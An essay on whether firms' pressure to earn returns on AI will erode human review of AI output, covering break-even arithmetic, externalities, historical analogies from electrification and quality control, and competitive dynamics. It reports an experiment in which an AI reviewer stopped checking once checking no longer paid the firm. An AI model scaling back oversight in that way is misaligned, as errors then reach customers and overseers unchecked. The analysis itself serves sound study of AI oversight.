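# Will pressure to capture returns push firms to strip human oversight from AI workflows?

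## What counts as human oversight and when a firm gains by dropping it

A general purpose technology is one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electric power and computers are the usual examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now often included. These technologies have tended to pay off late, after firms reorganized work around them. In many AI workflows, the slowest remaining step is a person reading the AI's output before anyone acts on it. This review catches errors, but it also costs wages and delays the work, so a firm disappointed with its return on AI has a reason to do less of it.

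A firm's return on AI is what it gains from using AI relative to everything it spends to do so, including the spending on checking. *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI models with human experts on real work tasks, calculates the speedup from AI in two ways. The naive way divides the time a person needs for a task by the time the model needs. The more realistic way adds to the model's time the time an expert takes to review its attempt, and to redo the task when the attempt falls short. Suppose, for illustration, that a person takes 100 minutes, the model takes 1, review takes 20, and half of the attempts fail. The naive ratio is 100. With review and rework, the task takes 1 + 20 + 50 = 71 minutes on average, so the work goes only 1.4 times as fast. If the model improves until 95% of attempts succeed, the average falls to 26 minutes, because less work has to be redone, but review still takes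 20 of them.

### An agent, a clerk and a refund

An online shop that sells expensive goods might hand its refund requests to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to look things up and take actions over several steps. The agent reads the complaint, finds the order, compares it with the shop's policy and drafts a decision. A clerk then approves, changes or rejects the draft before any money moves.

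Arrangements like this exist. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes an AI assistant that drafted messages for human staff at the Chinese shopping site Taobao in early 2024. One message described the customer's problem and another proposed a solution. The software company DBOS documents a refund agent that emails an administrator when an order exceeds a set cost and waits for their decision. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI advises developers to plan for human intervention early in deployment and to have agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to people.

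The clerk's approval is a human checkpoint, a step in a workflow where a person must inspect or approve AI output before it takes effect. Human oversight is broader and includes all the ways people inspect, correct or stop AI work, including checkpoints, sampling, monitoring and audits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it similarly, as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

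Practitioners often classify these arrangements by the person's role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from a person on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and looks at aggregate results. Some writers, such as Baum and Laux in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), use "oversight" more narrowly, for someone outside the decision process who can correct it. Under their definition, a clerk whose click the process needs is part of the process, and a clerk who merely rubber-stamps provides no meaningful oversight. The broad sense suits a question about firms better, because a firm can drop a checkpoint and still oversee the work by other means. The people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that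 a human in the loop is today's default, and widely expected a move toward people on the loop as confidence grows.

### Five changes that look alike

The claim that a firm has "taken the human out" can refer to any of five changes, which differ a good deal in what the firm gives up.

If the shop removes the checkpoint, the agent issues refunds by itself, and the staff learn of a mistake when a customer complains or the accounts don't balance.

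The clerk may instead review only some of the drafts. If the shop picks them at random, it keeps a running estimate of how often the agent errs. If it picks the doubtful ones, it catches more errors per hour, as long as something marks them as doubtful. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six document-heavy tasks of the kind financial firms do through four AI models. When the tool stated no confidence in its answers, a reviewer had no basis for skipping any and had to check all the output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share to check fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a live deployment would probably do worse.

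Third, a firm could replace the clerk with an automated check, either a fixed rule or a second AI model that compares each draft with the policy. Every draft would still be checked, but not by a person. The two systems may share blind spots, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI checking AI produces false confidence for this reason. Ahuja tried a weak form of AI checking, in which the tool re-read its own answers. The share needing human review fell a little further, to 44%, and the tolerance held in 16 set-ups instead of 17, too small a difference to support a conclusion.

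The firm may also keep the clerk while the review becomes less thorough. For example, when the load rises from eighty drafts a day to four hundred, the clerk reads the agent's summary of the order history instead of opening the history itself. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls the end result "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer remains in the procedure but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, also weakens the review, even when the clerk has plenty of time.

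Lastly, reviewers may lose the skill to review. A clerk who has approved drafts for two years may no longer be able to work out a difficult refund from the policy, and a new clerk may never have learned. Mitchell and colleagues put this loss at the center of their argument, since using AI agents wears down the abilities needed to check them.

All of these are forms of oversight erosion, meaning a fall in the share of AI work that people check, or in how carefully they check it, whether or not anyone decided on it. The automated check is the least obvious case, but it counts because people check less, even if fewer errors get through. Removing a checkpoint is a decision made at a specific time, but review often thins and skill often fades without anyone deciding on it. A firm where both have gone far can still truthfully say that a person approves every refund.

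### The break-even rule for review

Whether a check pays depends on four quantities:

- c, the cost of reviewing one item
- p, the error rate, or the chance that an item contains an error
- d, the share of errors that the reviewer catches and puts right
- L, the loss the firm bears for each error that takes effect

Without review, the firm expects to lose p × L on each item. With review it pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on the errors the reviewer misses. Subtract one from the other, and review pays when

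c < p × d × L.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same condition in another form, in which review is worthwhile when the probability that an item is correct is below 1 − r − c/L. Here r is the chance that an error remains after review. The two conditions are identical when the probability that an item is correct is written as 1 − p and r as p × (1 − d).

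Long before AI, the quality-control statistician W. E. Deming proposed a version of the rule above for factories, with d equal to 1. He divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. Under his rule, a factory inspects every piece if the share of defectives exceeds that ratio, and none otherwise. The engineer Papadakis analyzed manufacturing cases in which following this criterion saved money. Deming wanted to improve the process until inspection could stop, but in several of those cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. The criterion also depends on a stable process, and a refund agent's error rate can jump when the shop changes its policy or its AI model, or when fraudsters find a new trick.

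In the shop example, suppose that a review costs $40, the clerk catches 60% of the agent's errors, and each error that gets through costs the shop $2,000. The agent errs in 5% of cases at first, but then improves.

| Whose loss counts | Error rate (p) | Loss per error (L) | Loss avoided per review (p × d × L) | Cost of review (c) | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's | 5% | $2,000 | $60 | $40 | Yes |
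| The firm's | 1% | $2,000 | $12 | $40 | No |
| Everyone's | 1% | $10,000 | $60 | $40 | Yes |

At a 5% error rate, each $40 review saves the shop $60 in losses, so the shop keeps the clerk. At 1%, a review saves only $12, so the shop lets the clerk go. That decision need not be reckless if the shop bears the whole loss from errors, since it would otherwise be paying $40 to avoid losing $12.

In the third row, the shop gains by dropping review, but others may lose more. Suppose each error costs $10,000 in total, of which customers and other outsiders bear $8,000. At a 1% error rate, review then prevents $60 in losses per item. Dropping it saves the shop $28 per item but costs outsiders $48, a net loss of $20. Economists call a cost that falls on others, and that the firm therefore leaves out of its calculation, an externality. With these numbers, the shop stops reviewing once the error rate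 falls below about 3.3%, although review remains worthwhile for society down to about 0.7%. Between those rates, even a well-run firm with accurate figures drops a check that society would keep. Catalini and colleagues expect such cases to multiply as AI agents outgrow people's capacity to check them, until deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational" while the risk falls on everyone.

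Law can narrow the gap by making the firm pay for more of the harm, which raises L. It can also require oversight. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in one annex of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to those in another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. An ordinary refund desk is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the firm's choice there still depends on the arithmetic.

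### Putting numbers in the rule

A firm rarely knows any of the four quantities well, and L is perhaps the hardest to estimate. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, describes Deming's formula as beyond criticism except for the cost of accepting a defective item, which is mostly damage to the company's reputation and is hard to quantify. A firm that counts only the refunds it paid by mistake will underestimate L and stop checking too soon.

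The error rate is easier to measure, but only while somebody is checking. Lonkar notes that a run of items without an error does not prove an error rate of zero, and gives a formula for how long the run must be to show that the rate is below a given threshold. The shop needs 89 flawless drafts in a row to be 95% confident that its agent's error rate is below the shop's own threshold of 3.3%, and 448 for society's threshold of 0.7%. Both figures assume independent cases and a reviewer who catches every error, and a clerk who catches 60% falls well short of that. If the shop stops reviewing altogether, it can no longer measure the error rate, which is a good reason to keep checking a random sample even where full review costs more than it saves.

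Deming's all-or-nothing answer holds when the inspector cannot tell one piece from another, but a firm can see that a $30 refund to a regular customer is safer than a $3,000 refund to a new account. It can therefore apply the rule to each draft separately. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that, if the review budget is limited and the error estimates are accurate, the cheapest policy is to send people the cases where review is expected to save the most.

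The catch rate, d, depends on what the reviewer sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong figure in one of its later steps. Removing the checkpoint saves c and gives up p × d × L on every draft, and reviewing only some drafts has the same effect on those left unreviewed. Less thorough review lowers both c and d. The catch rate can also fall over time as the reviewer's skill fades, while c stays the same. If the clerk's catch rate halves to 30%, then even at the original 5% error rate each review avoids $30 of losses at a cost of $40. The firm could then correctly conclude that the check is not worth having, but only because it had neglected the check.

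The cost of a review, c, should include delay as well as wages. While the clerk reads one draft, the others wait, and the cost of that waiting climbs steeply as the clerk runs out of spare time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this with a standard queueing formula in which the average wait grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use. That factor is 1 when reviewers are busy half the time and 9 when they are busy 90% of the time. If each review at the shop holds up other refunds at a cost of $25, c rises from $40 to $65 and the check fails the test even at a 5% error rate. In the paper's model, a reviewer skips every draft whose estimated risk of error is below a threshold, and the threshold rises with congestion. In one numerical example, a shift toward riskier drafts lengthened the queue so much that the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%.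 These figures come from assumed parameters, not a real office, but reviewers don't have to be lazy or biased for the effect to occur. Even a conscientious reviewer with a long queue will let more drafts through unread, possibly when more of them are wrong.

In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer behaved much as the rule predicts. The prompt said that checking every line of a draft took 27 minutes and that an escaped error lost 10 hours, so full checking saved time on average only if the error rate was above 4.5%. When told the error rate, the model checked either everything or nothing in almost every review, and it switched between the two near the break-even point. This is not direct evidence about people, but it suggests that if a firm replaces its clerk with an AI reviewer and values errors at what they cost the firm, the reviewer may stop checking when checking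 no longer benefits the firm.

Three views about what firms will do differ mainly over the size of these quantities. The first is that competition will remove human checks, because c is large and growing, outsiders bear much of the loss, and a firm that keeps paying for review will lose business to one that doesn't. The second is that many checks should go, because p is low and falling and human reviewers catch too little to justify their cost. The third is that firms will keep their checks or restore them, because L turns out to be larger than it looked once lawsuits, lost customers and repairs are counted. The first view also includes a claim that the rule leaves out, which is that rivals may force a firm to drop the clerk even if it has calculated correctly and would rather not. Apart from that claim, the three views are largely compatible, since each could be right about a different workflow.

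## What electricity and computers showed about returns and reorganized work

The belief that firms must reorganize work before AI pays off draws on two earlier cases, the electrification of factories and the spread of business computers. In both, firms bought the new technology for decades before productivity statistics showed much gain. Someone who sees human review as a leftover from the old way of working could cite both cases as reasons to remove it. How well the cases support removing it depends on what firms changed when the gains came and how they checked work afterward.

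### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

Until the late nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in most factories. It turned metal line shafts that ran along the ceiling the full length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work called for. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, notes that all the shafting turned from morning until night no matter how few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

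Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. For about a decade they mostly replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. During the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A department could then run or stop by itself, and its machines no longer had to line up with a central shaft. Unit drive put a motor on each machine and eliminated line shafts. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but it became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

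Devine's figures for US manufacturing show how late the gains came. Both productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose 12% between 1909 and 1919, and 72% over the next decade. Output per unit of capital rose by about half after falling for forty years.

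Energy savings cannot explain a jump of that size. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even the largest saving was less than 1% of total cost. The larger gains came from the layout. With a motor on each machine, a manufacturer could arrange the machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes where the belts had been, and move or repair one machine while the rest kept running. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers, who often estimated that output rose 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. These estimates came from enthusiasts, but the later statistics support the same conclusion.

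The delay had several causes. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors, and utilities supplied cheap electricity to most factories only after about 1914. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow pace largely to the old plants. Replacing a steam-powered factory that still worked did not pay, and the older equipment limited the gains from new motors installed beside it. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms built new, often single-story factories around unit drive.

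David and Wright measure the result with total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a firm or an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital combined. In US manufacturing, TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than many separate inventions. David's earlier article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), made the comparison between electricity and computers famous. It linked about half of the acceleration to growth in electric motor capacity.

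Labor markets changed at the same time. Before 1914, more than a million immigrants arrived from Europe each year. War and then legislation stopped this, and after 1920 real hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Firms hired more selectively and kept their workers longer. David and Wright argue that electrified factories made good use of these workers. A fast, tightly connected production line was easily disrupted, so reliable and experienced staff were more valuable, and workers whose machines had their own motors had more room to specialize and use judgment.

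British factories electrified too, with smaller gains. Their TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. The comparison is rough because Britain had also lost export markets and kept an overvalued currency, but David and Wright trace part of the gap to training. British apprenticeship was declining and nothing replaced it, while American employers could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates. Electric motors apparently raised productivity less where firms could not find suitably trained workers. This bears on human oversight because the most successful reorganization relied more on the discretion of ordinary workers than the old factory had.

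### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this mismatch the productivity paradox. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that US output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, 2.25 percentage points slower than between 1950 and 1972. Some economists thought the statistics missed real gains, while others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David held that the gains would come, but only after a long and expensive transition like the one from steam to electricity. According to David and Wright's figures, computers had spread about as far through the US economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American manufacturing around 1900.

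The economist Daniel Sichel had a simpler explanation, that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. In growth accounting, an input's contribution to output growth is its share of income times its growth rate. For 1987 to 1993, Sichel put computer hardware at 0.9% of income, growing by 17% a year, and software at 0.7%, growing by 15%. Together they added 0.9% × 17% + 0.7% × 15%, or about 0.26 percentage points a year, to output growth. David replied that this could be correct without explaining the collapse in TFP growth.

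Productivity growth rose by about a percentage point in the second half of the 1990s. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the rising contribution of capital since 1995 added close to a percentage point to US growth, and investment in information technology made up more than half of that. The timing fits David's account of a long transition. However, much of the gain came from firms buying more equipment as its price fell and from faster progress in the industries that made it, neither of which required firms to reorganize their offices.

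Better evidence on reorganization comes from individual firms. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, studied about 300 large US firms. They combined data on each firm's computers with a survey of how it organized work, such as whether teams managed themselves and employees decided the pace and methods of their own tasks. Firms with more computers tended to decentralize decisions and employ more educated workers, and computers were associated with higher productivity mainly in firms that had also made these changes. Well-run firms may do all of these things, so the study does not prove that decentralizing raised the returns on computers.

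Decentralizing a decision removes a kind of checkpoint, because an employee no longer waits for a supervisor's approval. But in these firms a person still made the decision, usually one who knew the work at first hand. When an AI refund agent acts without the clerk's approval, software makes the decision, and the computer era offers little evidence about that change.

### The productivity J-curve

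Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, put the idea of a costly transition into the terms of growth accounting. Statisticians estimate TFP growth as

TFP growth = g(Y) − s(L) × g(L) − s(K) × g(K).

Here g(Y), g(L) and g(K) are the growth rates of output, labor and capital, and s(L) and s(K) are the shares of income that go to labor and capital. A new technology also needs complementary investment, meaning spending on new processes, skills and organization before the technology pays off. The statistics omit most of what this spending creates. While firms are building it, it isn't counted as output, so measured TFP growth is too low. Later it helps produce ordinary goods but isn't counted as an input, so measured TFP growth is too high. Measured productivity therefore dips or stalls and then rises, forming a J-shaped curve.

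Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. In the first year, ten of them stop production work to redesign the workflow and train their colleagues. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10% because the measure leaves out the new workflow they created. From the second year, all 100 workers are back in production and the new workflow adds 2 units a year. Output rises to 102 units, so measured productivity jumps by 13% in one year. The firm was no less efficient in the first year and only slightly more efficient afterward. It gave up 10 units of output for an investment with a 20% annual return, and it needs five years to recover them.

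Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official measure by the end of 2017, after correcting for the unrecorded assets that went with computer hardware and software.

Under the same accounting, a firm that moves ten people from checking to production immediately raises its output and measured productivity. It gives up protection against errors, but that protection wasn't recorded as output either. The losses may arrive a year later, or fall on customers and never reach the firm's accounts. A firm that is in the dip and under pressure to show a return can therefore improve its figures quickly by cutting work whose value it does not measure, whether or not the work was worth doing.

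### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used US Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 to look for a J-curve inside manufacturing firms. The AI in these surveys predated the language models behind today's agents and was mostly predictive, such as cameras that recognize defects or software that forecasts sales and schedules maintenance. About 23% of plants used any of it in 2021.

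In the short run, AI use was associated with lower productivity. A plant whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had about 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for its size, industry, capital, management and other digital tools. When McElheran and colleagues compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, they found a loss of around 2%. Another method, based on whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to adoption, produced an estimated loss of about 44%. This method assumes that such expertise affects productivity only through AI use. The estimate applies to plants whose adoption depended on having that expertise, roughly 3% of the sample, so it is a poor guide to the typical plant.

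Unrecorded assets, as in the example above, explain only part of the dip. Plants that adopted AI also accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and shed workers, which are signs of real disruption. Half-finished goods can serve as a buffer when one stage of production fails, and McElheran and colleagues suggest that plants unsure of their AI might even run backup production lines. If so, some firms add safeguards early in adoption and must decide whether to remove them later, when the system seems to work.

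Among firms that survived, those that used more AI by 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in output per worker. McElheran and colleagues warn that these gains are probably somewhat overstated, and they could not tell when the gains outweighed the earlier losses. The evidence for the recovery is therefore weaker than the evidence for the dip.

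Plants at least 25 years old bore most of the losses, partly because they dropped structured management practices as they used more AI. These practices are routines for setting production targets, tracking performance and finding the causes of problems. Older plants cut back especially on having non-managers review performance figures and on making production targets widely known. McElheran and colleagues describe such routines at one car plant, where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve the process for everyone doing similar work.

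The share of the loss that this explains differs between versions of the study. The version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) that the Census Bureau posted in April put the share at roughly one third, and MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reported a similar figure. The December version puts it at roughly half. It estimates that losing these practices alone would lower TFP by 32%, against a total loss of 68% from AI use at older plants. (Both are again the very large estimates that apply to a small group of plants.) But percentage losses compound, so it is better to divide them using logarithms, in which the practices account for 0.40 out of 1.13, or about 35%. "A third to a half" is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

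These practices differ from review of AI output. A clerk who approves a refund checks one decision before it takes effect, whereas a performance review looks at how the whole line has been running. The study did not measure whether anyone checked the AI's predictions, and a plant could have given up its whiteboards and still checked every prediction. The study does suggest that firms adopting AI can discard human routines that were worth keeping. Those routines brought knowledge from the shop floor to people who could act on it, and the new systems apparently did not do this, at least at first.

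### What happened to inspection

Factories reorganized their inspection in the same period as they adopted unit drive. Inspectors had traditionally sorted finished goods into good and bad, often one at a time. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, proposed the control chart, which lets staff monitor the production process instead of sorting its products. They take regular samples, plot the results and draw limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the average. They treat results within the limits as the ordinary variation of a stable process and investigate any result outside them, because it suggests that something specific has changed.

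The refund desk from the earlier example could use such a chart. Suppose staff check 200 randomly chosen drafts a day and normally find errors in 3% of them. The standard deviation of the daily rate is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200), or about 1.2 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at about 6.6%. Staff would treat up to 13 errors in a day as ordinary variation and investigate the agent at 14 or more.

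Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how to judge a batch from a sample, starting with a paper in 1929. An inspector might test 50 items from a large batch and accept the batch if no more than one is defective. Under this rule, about 91% of batches pass if 1% of their items are defective, but only about 3% pass if 10% are. Dodge and Romig designed their plans to give a stated level of protection with as little inspection as possible. When a batch failed under one of these plans, inspectors checked every item.

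In 1943 Dodge extended the method to goods that come off a line continuously. Inspectors begin by checking every item. After i items in a row without a defect, they check only a random fraction f, and as soon as they find a defect they go back to checking everything. If p is the defect rate, the share of items they inspect in the long run is

f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i).

With i = 50 and f = 10%, inspectors check about 16% of the items when 1% are defective, and 59% when 5% are. At a refund desk, the clerk's workload would fall as the agent improves and rise again if it gets worse. The rule would restore the checks without anyone having to argue for them.

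Deming wanted to make inspection unnecessary, and in 1950 he began teaching statistical methods to Japanese managers and engineers. Lean production, which grew out of Toyota's factories, has a similar aim. McElheran and colleagues describe lean plants as keeping little stock between stages so that defects show up quickly, and relying on workers to deal with exceptions as they occur.

Firms learned to inspect a fraction of what they made, and quality did not have to suffer, which gives real support to the view that many human checks should go. But they also measured the process, kept sampling its output and, under Dodge's plans, had a rule for returning to full inspection. Some of the human effort moved from sorting products to finding the causes of defects. Overall, firms moved and redesigned checks much more than they removed them. The redesign was itself a complementary investment, since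 somebody had to define a defect, draw the samples and learn the statistics. A firm that drops its clerk without doing any of this saves the wages but has not followed the factories' example.

### Where the comparison weakens

The line shaft carried power, and electric motors did that job better, so a factory lost nothing by removing its shafts. A human checkpoint is like the shaft in that the rest of the work has to be arranged around it. But the checkpoint's job is to catch errors, and a better AI agent makes fewer errors without catching the ones that remain. Electrification therefore supports removing the checkpoint only where something else catches those errors, or where they are too few or too minor to matter.

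Failures were also easier to see in a factory. Everyone in the room notices when a motor stops, but a wrong refund looks much like a right one and may be discovered months later or never. A manufacturer with a bad floor plan could see work pile up and try another layout, but a firm that has removed a check it needed may see no such sign of a problem.

Statistical quality control suits bolts and telephone parts better than an agent's decisions. It works best when an inspector can recognize a defect on sight, the process stays stable between samples, and defects occur independently. An agent that misreads a clause of the refund policy will get every case of that kind wrong, and a single rare error can cost more than a hundred common ones. Imperfect reviewers weaken the method further. At a 5% error rate, the chance of 50 drafts in a row passing inspection is about 8% if the clerk catches every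 error, but about 22% if the clerk catches only 60% of them, so under Dodge's rule the shop would relax its checking too early. Sampling may still be the shop's best option, but it needs a more careful design than the factories used.

David and Wright warn against using the electrical case as a forecast. A similar early adoption curve does not mean that a productivity surge must follow, because the outcome depends on choices that firms and governments have yet to make. Electricity and computers are also a selective sample, because people remember them for the returns they eventually produced.

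Perhaps the most important difference is that a firm can remove human approval from an AI workflow long before it has built any sampling or monitoring to replace it. A manufacturer had to install electric motors before taking down the line shafts, because otherwise the machines would have stopped. The expense of new buildings slowed the change further and gave engineers decades to learn what worked. A firm can switch off an approval step in an afternoon, and the work will continue faster than before.

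## The case that competition will remove human checks

People who expect competition to remove human checks argue that AI makes text, code and decisions faster and cheaper to produce, but people can't speed up their review to match. Review therefore takes up a growing share of the time and cost of each job. A firm that skips it can charge less or deliver sooner, and so take customers from its rivals. That firm also doesn't bear the full cost of its errors, because part of the harm falls on outsiders. On this account, even a careful manager who keeps reviewing loses business, and eventually has to drop the review or close the firm.

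### Review as the bottleneck

The arithmetic behind the argument is Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a machine does a share f of the job s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast.

Suppose a piece of work takes 8 hours to produce and 2 hours to review, and AI makes production ten times faster. Production then takes 0.8 hours, but review still takes 2.

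| What the firm reviews | Hours per job | Speed-up | Jobs in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, before AI | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Everything | 2.8 | 3.6 | 14 |
| A tenth of the work | 1.0 | 10 | 40 |
| Nothing | 0.8 | 12.5 | 50 |

With full review, checking grows from 20% of the job's time to 71%. Even if production took no time, the job would go only five times as fast.

Cheaper production does not by itself change the break-even rule for review, because a check still takes two hours and prevents the same losses. But in those two hours a worker could have produced a quarter of another job before AI, and can now produce two and a half. If the firm can sell the extra jobs, it gives up ten times as many jobs for each check as it did before. Review costs the same as before if the firm has no more customers to serve, so it is still worth paying for if it was then. The bottleneck argument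 is therefore strongest where demand grows as the work gets cheaper.

In the table, cutting review from all of the work to a tenth of it nearly triples a firm's output, but cutting it from a tenth to none adds only a quarter. On these numbers, competition gives firms a strong incentive to stop checking everything, but a much weaker one to stop checking a sample.

Coverage can fall without anyone choosing to cut it. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, writes the share of output that gets checked as

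checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G), up to a maximum of 1.

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do, V is the reviewers' available time, κ is the time they need per item and G is the number of items. Suppose machines can do a fifth of the checking and reviewers have just enough time for the rest. If output grows tenfold and the firm hires no more reviewers, the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. If machines can do all the checking (m = 1), the share doesn't fall.

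Firms may end up with too few human checks through ordinary budgeting. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies often budget for AI licenses before budgeting for the capacity to verify the AI's output. Verification already takes some of scientists' time. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

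Rising volume does not always reduce the number of reviews, however. Gan finds that reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, have kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident, so the strain may have reduced the depth of review instead. A conference can also ask authors and volunteers to review more papers, which a firm that pays its reviewers cannot do as easily.

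### The race between firms

At $100 an hour, the job above costs $280 with full review and $80 without. Before AI, it cost $1,000 with review and $800 without. A good reputation might have justified the extra $200, but it is harder to justify a cost three and a half times a rival's.

Suppose two firms sell the same service. One firm's weekly profit depends on what both of them do, and the other's figures mirror it.

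| | Rival reviews | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Firm drops review | $150,000 | $70,000 |

Each of two competing firms earns more by dropping human review, whatever the other does. But when both drop it, price competition passes most of the savings to customers, while each firm still bears its share of the losses from errors, so both earn less than they did before. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms could remove a check even though each would prefer that both keep it.

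This conclusion depends on the careful firm earning only $40,000 against a careless rival. If enough customers stayed with the careful firm to raise that to $80,000, it would do better to keep reviewing after its rival stopped. The market would then split, with one firm selling cheap unreviewed work and the other selling checked work at a higher price. Whether competition removes review altogether therefore depends largely on how many customers will pay for checked work.

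Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, argues in an article from MIT Sloan that calls to limit AI to augmenting human work are unlikely to hold in practice, because firms face competitive pressure to deploy it. He reasons from incentives and gives no data on firms that tried to resist that pressure. Catalini and colleagues formally model only one race for advantage, which is between countries. Each country values its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, and safety slows capability down. Both countries neglect safety in this model because it assumes they place no value on safety.

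### A model of automation and verification

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini and colleagues, gives the fullest theory of why firms would deploy AI they have not checked. It ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and assigns each task two costs.

Cost to automate = i / K

Cost to verify = w × t(i) / S

K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on, w is the wage, and S is the stock of human experience. The time it takes to find out whether an output is good is t(i). A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show up. Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it when verifying it costs less than a verification budget, B. These two tests sort tasks into four zones.

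| | Firms can afford to verify | Firms can't afford to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a worker | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| AI costs more than a worker | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

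Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which AI can do 40 cheaply and people can afford to check 60. If AI's ability to do a task is unrelated to people's ability to check it, 24 of the tasks AI can do are in the safe zone and 16 are in the risky one. When K doubles, AI can do 80 tasks, of which 48 are safe and 32 risky, and the measurability gap rises from −20 to +20 percentage points. The gap is an imperfect warning sign, since there were already 16 risky tasks when it was negative. Catalini and colleagues note this and treat the risky zone as the real source of danger.

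A firm could leave the risky tasks to people. To explain why it might not, the paper turns to the firm's verification budget. The firm chooses B to minimize

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × A.

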